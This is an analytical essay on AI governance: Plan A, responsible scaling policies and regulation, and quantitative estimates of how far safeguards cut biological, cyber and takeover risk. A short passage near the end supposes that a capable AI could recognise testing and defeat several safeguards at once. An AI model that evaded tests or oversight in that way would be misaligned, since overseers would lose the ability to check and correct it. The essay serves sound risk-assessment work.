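The Plan A deal would ban rapid intelligence explosions, slow the search for better training methods, and make companies publish nearly all their research. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the EA Forum, calls this openness the deal's main mechanism, because the two governments would use it to decide what to forbid. A scaling policy lists dangerous abilities in advance, whereas under Plan A the governments would watch each other's research and negotiate a ban when they saw something they disliked. That could catch a danger nobody had listed, but the governments would have no agreed rule to fall back on if they disagreed.

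The final pause works more like a capability threshold. Kokotajlo proposes stopping at expert level because he thinks people could probably still control such systems with fairly ordinary methods, and that they would be capable enough to transform the economy and help with research.

Plan A also supports the view that politicians need evidence before they act. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the text, the American government in the story agrees to the deal only after several alarming episodes convince it that events are getting out of control. No single model has to cross a threshold, but the plan still depends on people becoming frightened first, which may take too long. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that a deal in 2029 would come after that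 point.

The plan deals with hardware catch-up by letting countries build chips while making sure that a rival can destroy them. America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or disable them if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson, who raised the problem of dry tinder, would rather ban new data centres and let training methods improve. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative but preferred his version, partly because an algorithm, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed once someone has invented it. Spare chips might also help with safety. If the only trustworthy design needed ten times as much computing power, a world with plenty of chips could still run it.

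The plan's authors don't expect it to happen. 80,000 Hours reports their estimate of its chances as 5–20%, while *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), a critical essay, reports individual estimates of 3–15%. The essay also reports that the authors' analysis gives the deal a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk stays constant. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan.

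Greenblatt said that the plan was unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because he thought a partial or badly executed version would still help. He and Lifland may still disagree about how much a regime can reduce risk, since someone who expects a reduction by a factor of 1.25 and someone who expects a factor of 5 can both prefer the same plan to every alternative they know of.

### Why not stop completely, or not slow down at all?

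Plan A is sympathetic to shutting down frontier development altogether, which it calls Plan S. A co-author wrote under the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Plan A's main objection to a shutdown is that it wouldn't last. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades before Russia and America fell out over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Plan A also expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a secret project would need more than ten years to build a decisive lead with those chips, so a shutdown that lasted much longer would carry a growing risk.

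Soares draws the opposite conclusion. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. Another critic, commenting on the announcement, thought researchers would probably find a way to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety arguments, though he was open to the idea if there were enough political support.

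Many people who reject any slowdown don't share its premises about superintelligence. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* concedes that anyone who thinks superintelligence isn't coming soon should oppose the plan, since it would impose large burdens to prevent something that isn't about to happen. A conditional stop is much more attractive to people with that view, because it would burden them little if they turn out to be right.

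Other critics accept the danger but doubt that the plan is politically feasible. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that even if America and China both feared uncontrolled AI, there might be no deal that both would find worth keeping. The plan's scenario assumes that the American government chooses well, so it isn't evidence of how likely that is. Critics also object that control over the world's chips would give governments a dangerous amount of power. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would make power less concentrated, because openness and a slower pace would make it harder for any company or president to get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else.

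Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down without stopping. In September 2026 he called on the industry to "pace the frontier". His November proposal would limit AI self-improvement and let regulators block training. The limit would be an unconditional slowdown, since it could begin before any model crossed a threshold, and the power to block training would work as a conditional stop. The proposal resembles the early years of Plan A in that respect.

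A government that waits for evidence of danger before stopping still needs to prepare in advance. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for checking what happens inside a rival's data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If a government hasn't started by 2027, then in 2029 it may have the evidence and the political will to stop, but no way to check that anyone else has stopped.

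## Do scaling policies make stronger regulation more or less likely?

So far, company scaling policies seem to have helped legislators pass laws that require developers to publish safety rules, but there is little sign that they have made it easier to pass laws that would force developers to stop development. People who agree on how much risk would remain under a regulator-backed regime may still disagree about whether promoting today's company policies makes that regime more likely. Some may think governments can learn how to regulate from these policies, while others think governments will take them as evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

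To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the full regime and 5% with it, and the regime has a 30% chance of being adopted if no company publishes a policy. Voluntary policies make companies slightly more careful, which lowers the risk without the regime to 19%. They also raise or lower the regime's chance of adoption by ten percentage points.

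| | Chance of the full regime | Risk without the regime | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary policies | 30% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Policies help regulation | 40% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Policies hinder regulation | 20% | 19% | 16.2% |

In the bottom row, the policies make companies safer but raise the overall risk. For the overall risk to stay the same, the risk without the regime would have to fall to about 18%.

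The more someone expects regulation to reduce risk, the more reason they have to worry that voluntary policies might delay it. Lifland expects little from it. If regulation cut the risk only from 20% to 16%, voluntary policies that made it ten percentage points less likely would still lower the overall risk, from 18.8% to 18.4%.

### The case for starting with companies

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano expected voluntary policies to help in several ways. Companies that tested for dangerous capabilities would build procedures and experience that regulators could use, and information about existing practice could justify a law. Published policies would also give outsiders specific commitments to criticise. He thought the policies would make it more respectable to say that AI development might need serious precautions.

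He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies made regulation harder. He also said that he wasn't an expert on the politics, and that he had mostly recommended the policies where the likely alternative was less action. That condition matters because a voluntary policy can't prevent a law that wouldn't have passed anyway.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled hoping that if politicians wanted strong rules, they would treat what companies already did as a "floor". If they didn't want strong rules, voluntary practice might be the best anyone could get.

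Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its first policy, described the route to regulation in more detail in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities. Their policies would openly leave unspecified what evidence could show that the most dangerous models were safe, because nobody yet knew. Governments would then turn the policies into law. By the time anyone had to specify that evidence, researchers would have learned to check a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden aims, and the law would require such a check. Companies that couldn't pass would have to move resources from scaling to research until they could. Hubinger offered this as one way for things to go well, not as a forecast.

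He thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once 80% of companies had accepted a standard. He also expected companies to give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so it made sense to ask for the commitment early. He quoted a passage on how American presidents' successes in Congress tend to increase their influence instead of using it up. A campaign for voluntary policies could similarly win something small and build on it.

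A commenter on Christiano's post made the same point about regulation in general, arguing that campaigning for a weak measure doesn't use up a fixed supply of political influence. In the commenter's view, governments can always add stricter rules later, an existing agency can easily take on more work, and new leaders usually prefer passing their own laws to repealing old ones.

These reasons to expect a weak law to grow apply less well to a company's policy. Publishing a policy creates no public agency, and the company can withdraw it without asking a legislature. The process the participant described starts only after a government has passed a law.

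### The case that they get in the way

simeon_c, whose critique compared scaling policies with ordinary risk management, worried that governments would copy the wrong thing. A limit on the probability of harm, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, gives regulators a number that they can argue over and tighten. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the theoretical chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the best plants in operation reach about 1 in a million. An official who learns that a model can help biology graduates make a weapon has no such number to tighten.

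He expected companies to lobby for a weak version of scaling policies by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation. Officials would struggle to tell the weak version from a strong one because nobody had quantified the details that separated them. They might also prefer the weak version because it seemed to involve no trade-off between safety and progress.

He proposed changes to prevent this. He wanted advocates to build on existing risk-management standards and to distinguish voluntary commitments more clearly from proposals for public policy. He also wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists, who would estimate how dangerous models at Anthropic's next safety level would be. When he informally asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew, their estimates of the yearly chance of extinction from such models were as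 high as 5%.

Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough to enforce a legal limit on them. simeon_c answered that nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s and improved with practice. The two sides have since moved closer together. Karnofsky now says that if governments asked him how to keep risks low, he would recommend something like American drug regulation, which requires developers to make the case that their products' risks are low.

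Some critics thought the name alone could mislead people. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka complained that the name implied a company could scale responsibly and would normally keep scaling. A commenter elsewhere compared it to a "responsible fishing policy", which nobody would expect to end fishing. Habryka suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Greenblatt preferred that name but noted that it left out the protective measures, and he wasn't sure how much names mattered. Christiano conceded that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name if it gave people a false sense of security.

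The name "responsible scaling policy" has probably had little effect on legislation. California's law requires a "framework", a word many companies also use. But the laws in California and New York rest on the assumption Habryka objected to, since they let a developer continue unless it decides for itself to stop.

Habryka also thought supporters were defending an ideal policy when the only real one was Anthropic's, which left the most important decisions for later. He and Greenblatt gave roughly a 60% chance that within two years Anthropic would specify tests and some protection for its more dangerous levels, provided its models had not reached the level before. Habryka feared the other 40%, in which the policy would have persuaded people to stop pressing Anthropic but the missing parts would never be written. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its higher levels were still largely undefined,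 and it restructured the policy instead of completing it.

A commenter under Hubinger's post worried that policymakers would conclude the companies had the problem under control. METR revised its page in October 2023 to prevent a similar impression, but politicians were also hearing from the companies. While explaining Anthropic's policy on a podcast that month, Amodei called an indefinite pause an extreme position that didn't make much sense to him. Another critic spoke of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, and expected companies to lobby governments to adopt the companies' untested framework.

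### What lawmakers took from the companies

Anthropic claims that the principles behind these policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before any scaling policy existed. Still, the two state laws and the code all require developers to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and some companies were already writing them before any of these rules took effect. Karnofsky also thinks that a requirement to have such a policy is a substantial part of the most promising legislation.

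But in February 2026 he wrote that nobody had come close to passing a law that required specific, ambitious protections or a pause. (The European code is a partial exception.) In his experience, officials care a lot about what companies can do without slowing down much, so it is far easier to require something that developers already do.

If he is right, company practice gives the law a starting point but also limits how strict it can be. A company that builds good filters against questions about biological weapons shows officials that a law could require them. Anthropic says it developed such filters to comply with its policy, and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones. A promise to pause doesn't show that a law could require pausing until a company has made a serious sacrifice to keep it.

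Publishing a framework also didn't commit companies to supporting a similar law. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic supported SB 53, which doesn't include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

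This history fits simeon_c's prediction better than Hubinger's. Companies that accepted safety rules in principle resisted a stricter law, and a weaker one passed instead. But the frameworks may not have caused the stricter bill to fail, since the companies might have fought it just as hard without them.

Anthropic then dropped its promise to pause, and no American law had yet made such a promise binding. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and it lets companies change their frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thezvi reported the complaint that if Anthropic couldn't make the commitment, there was no reason for anyone else to. Karnofsky thought officials might dismiss companies' safety claims as empty talk, or might conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation, and he considered both conclusions mostly true. Legislators can still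 copy the stricter measures, because Anthropic kept them as recommendations for the whole industry, but they can no longer point to a company that has promised to follow those measures even if others don't.

The rewrite also exposed a tension between two things Christiano wanted from these policies: real consequences and useful information for regulators. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly measures or pause. GovAI explain that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. Loosening the consequences makes it easier for a company to be honest about danger, but it also makes that honesty less useful because less happens as a result. A regulator that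 ran or checked the tests itself would have no product to delay, so it could keep the consequences without having the same incentive to find that models fell short.

By early 2025, a reader reviewing Hubinger's post saw no likely way to get reasonable policies at 80% of companies in time, and doubted that lasting US regulation would follow even if 80% had them. Shortly after Anthropic's rewrite, Hubinger appears to have commented that the policies were now "extremely unlikely" to translate into regulation. That comment came before the Hugging Face attack and before Amodei proposed letting regulators block training. If a strong law does follow, it will be hard to separate the effect of three years of company policies from that of a few frightening months.

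### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (8 June 2026), Michael Dickens looked for evidence on whether weak regulations in general lead to stronger ones. His brief review of the research was inconclusive. He could think of some weak regulations that were followed by strong ones and others that weren't. Even where strong rules followed, a change in public attitudes might have produced both the weak and the strong rules.

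The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some pointed the other way. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about regulation, because a person deciding whether to do a favour is in a very different position from a legislature under industry pressure.

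Dickens suggested more concrete ways weak rules could help. A government that wants to halt dangerous training has to know who can carry it out, so reporting requirements now could make a halt easier to enforce later. Published tests and protection for whistleblowers could reveal alarming behaviour. However, politicians might feel that they had already dealt with AI, and campaigners would have less time to push for stronger laws.

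Habryka thinks campaigners have already put effort into scaling policies that could have gone into stronger regulation. In what appears to be his comment on Karnofsky's post, he guessed that around 60% of the AI safety field's people and money had gone into plans built on tests and conditional commitments. He would have preferred more work on measures that slow development directly, such as legal liability for harm or limits on new data centres. Karnofsky, in what appears to be his reply, said that attempts to slow AI down had gained even less support, and that many people had worked on testing for other reasons. Neither can show what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere.

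American state laws are also mixed evidence. Illinois went further than California by adding audits, as the optimists would expect. But in New York, legislators passed a ban on dangerous releases, and the governor then negotiated its removal.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is puzzled that people who want rules against AI catastrophes so often oppose the targeted bills on offer. Dickens supports such bills too, though he thinks strong regulation would be much better. He argues that backing SB 53 or the RAISE Act has little downside when no stronger bill is competing with it. That reasoning works for a state law that other governments can improve on, but much less well for a weak national law that overrides stricter state ones, like the draft that Calvin accused Anthropic of sharing with Congress, because stronger rules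 could then no longer start in the states.

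## Are there firmer estimates than personal guesses?

Researchers have made more careful estimates for some kinds of AI misuse, mainly biological attacks and hacking. None covers AI takeover or a whole regulator-backed regime, and all depend on expert judgement. But they are easier to check than the 2023 figures, because either many people answered the same question or the researchers split one large guess into several smaller ones.

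### Forecasts of biological risk

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. TIME dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025. The median expert gave these answers:

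| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Overall forecast | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The experts' overall forecast allows for the chance that such AI will exist by 2028. Most of them expected it after 2030, so 0.3% is roughly the risk without AI's help.

The safeguards cut the total risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 68%, or about threefold. But safeguards on AI can only be expected to remove the risk that AI adds, which falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a reduction of 89%, or 9.5-fold. So for one kind of misuse, the median expert's answers come close to Christiano's tenfold cut.

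The 9.5 is fragile, because so little risk is left. If the last figure were 0.45% instead of 0.4%, the factor would be about 6, and at 0.35% it would be 19. (The experts also gave a risk of 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The 0.4% belongs with the 1.25%, since the institute asked about safeguards in the influenza scenario.)

The forecast also combines a measure that a scaling policy can supply with one that it can't. Under the first, AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most capable models private and make it harder to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Under the second, companies that make DNA to order would have to check their customers and look for suspicious requests.

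Suppose each measure, working independently, removes two thirds of the risk that AI adds. Together they leave a ninth of it, or about 0.1 points, which matches the experts' answer. A scaling policy without the screening would leave a third, or about 0.3 points, so AI's part of the risk would fall by a factor of 3 instead of 9.5. The two measures' real effects could be much less equal.

Even the part of the forecast that applies to AI companies assumes more than current policies provide. No company can stop a rival from publishing model weights, and open-weight models were only months behind the leading models in 2026. The forecast therefore fits a regime with wide international reach better than a national law.

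### How good were the forecasters?

Later tests showed that forecasters had underestimated AI in some cases and overestimated it in others. Most people in the institute's survey didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025.

A laboratory trial then suggested that forecasters were overestimating how much AI could help novices. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use AI models as well as the internet, and removed biosecurity safeguards from some of the models.

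Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the trial's results with the predictions of 77 forecasters. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five and four people respectively. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI.

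The results hardly changed forecasters' estimates of the risk. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters had disagreed widely before the results came in, with the middle half of all forecasts running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The trial matters for safeguards because a filter can only reduce risk by removing useful help that a model would otherwise have given novices. The institute's 89% applies to a future in which AI helps a great deal. Mid-2025 models seem to have been far from that, though newer models may be closer.

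### Following one attack step by step

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk of epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, using historical cases, surveys and interviews to estimate each step. Unlike a single overall forecast, the model shows which part of the problem a safeguard would change. The table gives its main estimates, first without help from AI and then with AI that coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

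| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
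| Expected attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The last row comes from multiplying the others. The three groups together add up to about 0.008 attacks a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti estimates that one attack in five would cause an epidemic, so AI raises the yearly risk of such an epidemic from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His own simulation, which uses a range for each number, gives 0.15% and 1.05%. Graduates account for about a fifth of the attacks without AI and three fifths with it.

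These figures assume no new safeguards, but the model shows where each safeguard would act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that filters deny AI's help to 80% of would-be attackers, whose chances return to what they were without it, and that screening by DNA suppliers halves everyone's chance of overcoming the practical obstacles.

| Safeguards | Yearly risk | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05% | 1 |
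| Filters on AI models | 0.33% | 3.2 |
| Screening by DNA suppliers | 0.53% | 2 |
| Both | 0.17% | 6.4 |

Even perfect filters could reduce the total risk by a factor of 7 at most, to 0.15%, because some people could carry out an attack without AI. To cut the risk that AI adds by a factor of 10, filters would have to stop 90% of would-be attackers from getting help from any AI model. A single company's filters may achieve very little if attackers can use an equally useful model that has none.

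Righetti's results are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75% for the yearly risk with AI. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6%. They had read his draft first, and some of his evidence came from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so the broad agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it appears.

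The proportion of risk removed can be much less uncertain than the risk itself. Nobody knows how many people would want to start an epidemic, but if the number were ten times higher, the risk would be about 10.5% without filters and 3.3% with them, still a 3.2-fold reduction. The unknown number cancels out as long as the filters stop the same share of attackers.

That condition may not hold, because the most determined attackers are probably the best at getting round filters. If filters stopped only half of the serious attackers, the factor would fall to 1.75. Researchers estimating the benefit of filters therefore most need to know what share of serious attackers the filters stop.

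There is little evidence about that share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as limited, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) faced the same lack of evidence about hacking in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the expected harm from a model by a number that depends on who can use it, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less for restricted access, and possibly more for published weights. They chose these multipliers as illustrations, and they call this the part of their model with the weakest evidence.

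### Models of hacking

Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data, so hacking should be easier to model than bioterrorism. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of different attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. Murray works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. He and his colleagues argue that scaling policies can't show how much protective measures reduce risk, because the policies measure capabilities instead.

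In the models, attackers have unrestricted access to AI, so the results estimate how much harm AI adds. A perfect filter could remove at most that much. In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage.

An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), suggests how large that limit might be for one step. Experts put the chance of successfully creating malware at 25% without AI, 30–35% with the models then available, and 40–65% with a model that could solve every task in a standard hacking test. Denying attackers such a model would cut their chance of success at that step by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. The effect on total harm could be larger, since AI may also let more people attempt attacks.

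Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached took part, and these experts estimated the values for one of the nine models. For the other eight, the team used an AI model to simulate experts. Where the team could compare the two, the human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the AI model's.

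### Surveys that cover more risks

Broader surveys come closer to the question about a whole regime, but they define the measures less precisely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations".

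For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts put the average chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% under business as usual and above 10% with the mitigations. They therefore expected the mitigations to reduce the risk by a factor of less than 2.2. These estimates cover both misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals, so they are more relevant to takeover than the biological forecasts.

The experts might still accept that a strong regulator could cut risk tenfold. Pragmatic mitigations may be much weaker than a regime that can stop development for years. The survey also counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, and many events of that size would be far less severe than a takeover.

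In other surveys, experts judge which measures work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts agreed most strongly on reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. Such agreement can help a regulator choose where to begin, but it is weak evidence of how much risk the measures would remove, since every expert could agree that a measure works while expecting it to remove only 1% of the risk.

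### Can other industries tell us?

In the 2023 exchange, the participant whose examples helped persuade Lifland to raise his factor said they would not be surprised if regulation had reduced harm at least tenfold in nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety. The only figures came from Wikipedia and were for fatal workplace accidents. They showed the seventeenfold gap between the Netherlands and the United States, and an Indian rate about 22 times the American one.

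Multiplying the two gaps would make an Indian worker about 370 times as likely to die at work as a Dutch one. The participant didn't credit all of that difference to better regulation, but thought that wealth alone was unlikely to explain the gap between two rich countries.

The mix of jobs could explain some of it. Suppose two countries have identical safety laws, and in both of them 10 in 100,000 workers die each year in dangerous jobs and 0.5 in 100,000 die in safe ones. If 5% of workers in the first country and 25% in the second have dangerous jobs, the second country's overall death rate is about three times as high. Countries may also count different deaths, for example by leaving out some road accidents. And a country that cares a lot about safety will probably have both strict laws and careful employers, a problem that also affects Greenblatt's sevenfold estimate.

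To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers need similar workplaces that get different treatment by chance. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors picked at random against 409 similar ones they could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, a reduction factor of 1.1.

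This doesn't show that workplace regulation as a whole has a small effect. All 818 workplaces had to obey the same laws, so the study measured only what an inspection added. Measuring the whole system's effect would require comparable workplaces without any safety laws. Nuclear power and medicines have the same problem, because countries with large nuclear or drug industries regulate them. These comparisons show that a large effect is possible, but they give little reason to prefer 10 over 1.25 for AI.

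### Why takeover is harder to estimate

Researchers can estimate the risk of misuse by studying past attacks, testing whether AI helps volunteers with a particular step, and paying specialists to try to get round a filter. Each result improves one number in the risk model. The risk of an AI takeover is harder to estimate because there are no past cases to study, and a capable AI system may recognise that it is being tested. It might also defeat several safeguards for the same reason, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then greatly understate the risk.

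The safeguards also work differently. A filter prevents an attack if it denies the attacker essential help, but the benefit of a stop depends on how difficult alignment is, which no laboratory trial has measured. Anterola and colleagues model the harm from hacking, but for AI that automates AI research, they set a threshold based on the speed of AI progress and don't estimate harm. They also judge the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical threshold, so even the better-grounded estimates remain disputed.

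### What a good study of the whole regime would ask

A better study of takeover risk would still rely on judgement, but it could remove much of the confusion in the 2023 figures. It would describe one regime in detail, including which countries take part, who can order a stop and who decides when it ends. It would then ask each person for:

- the risk of AI takeover if the law passes, and the risk in the same world if it narrowly fails
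- the chance that people recognise the danger in time, that the response then holds, and that it is enough, with each answer assuming that the earlier steps succeeded
- how those answers change if the longest possible stop is six months, three years or ten years
- how much more work alignment might need than it would get by default, including the chance that no amount would be enough
- forecasts of events due within a year or two, such as whether a company will miss a warning that its own staff later find in the records

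The last of these would show whose judgement deserves more weight, as the laboratory trial did for biology. People who answer short-term questions accurately may still be wrong about takeover, but a poor record would be a reason for caution.

The researchers should also publish each person's answers, because medians can hide the disagreement. Suppose three experts expect a regime to cut the risk from 1% to 0.8%, from 2% to 1.6%, and from 10% to 1%. Two of them expect the risk to fall by a factor of 1.25 and the third by a factor of 10, but the median falls from 2% to 1%, a factor of 2 that none of them expects.
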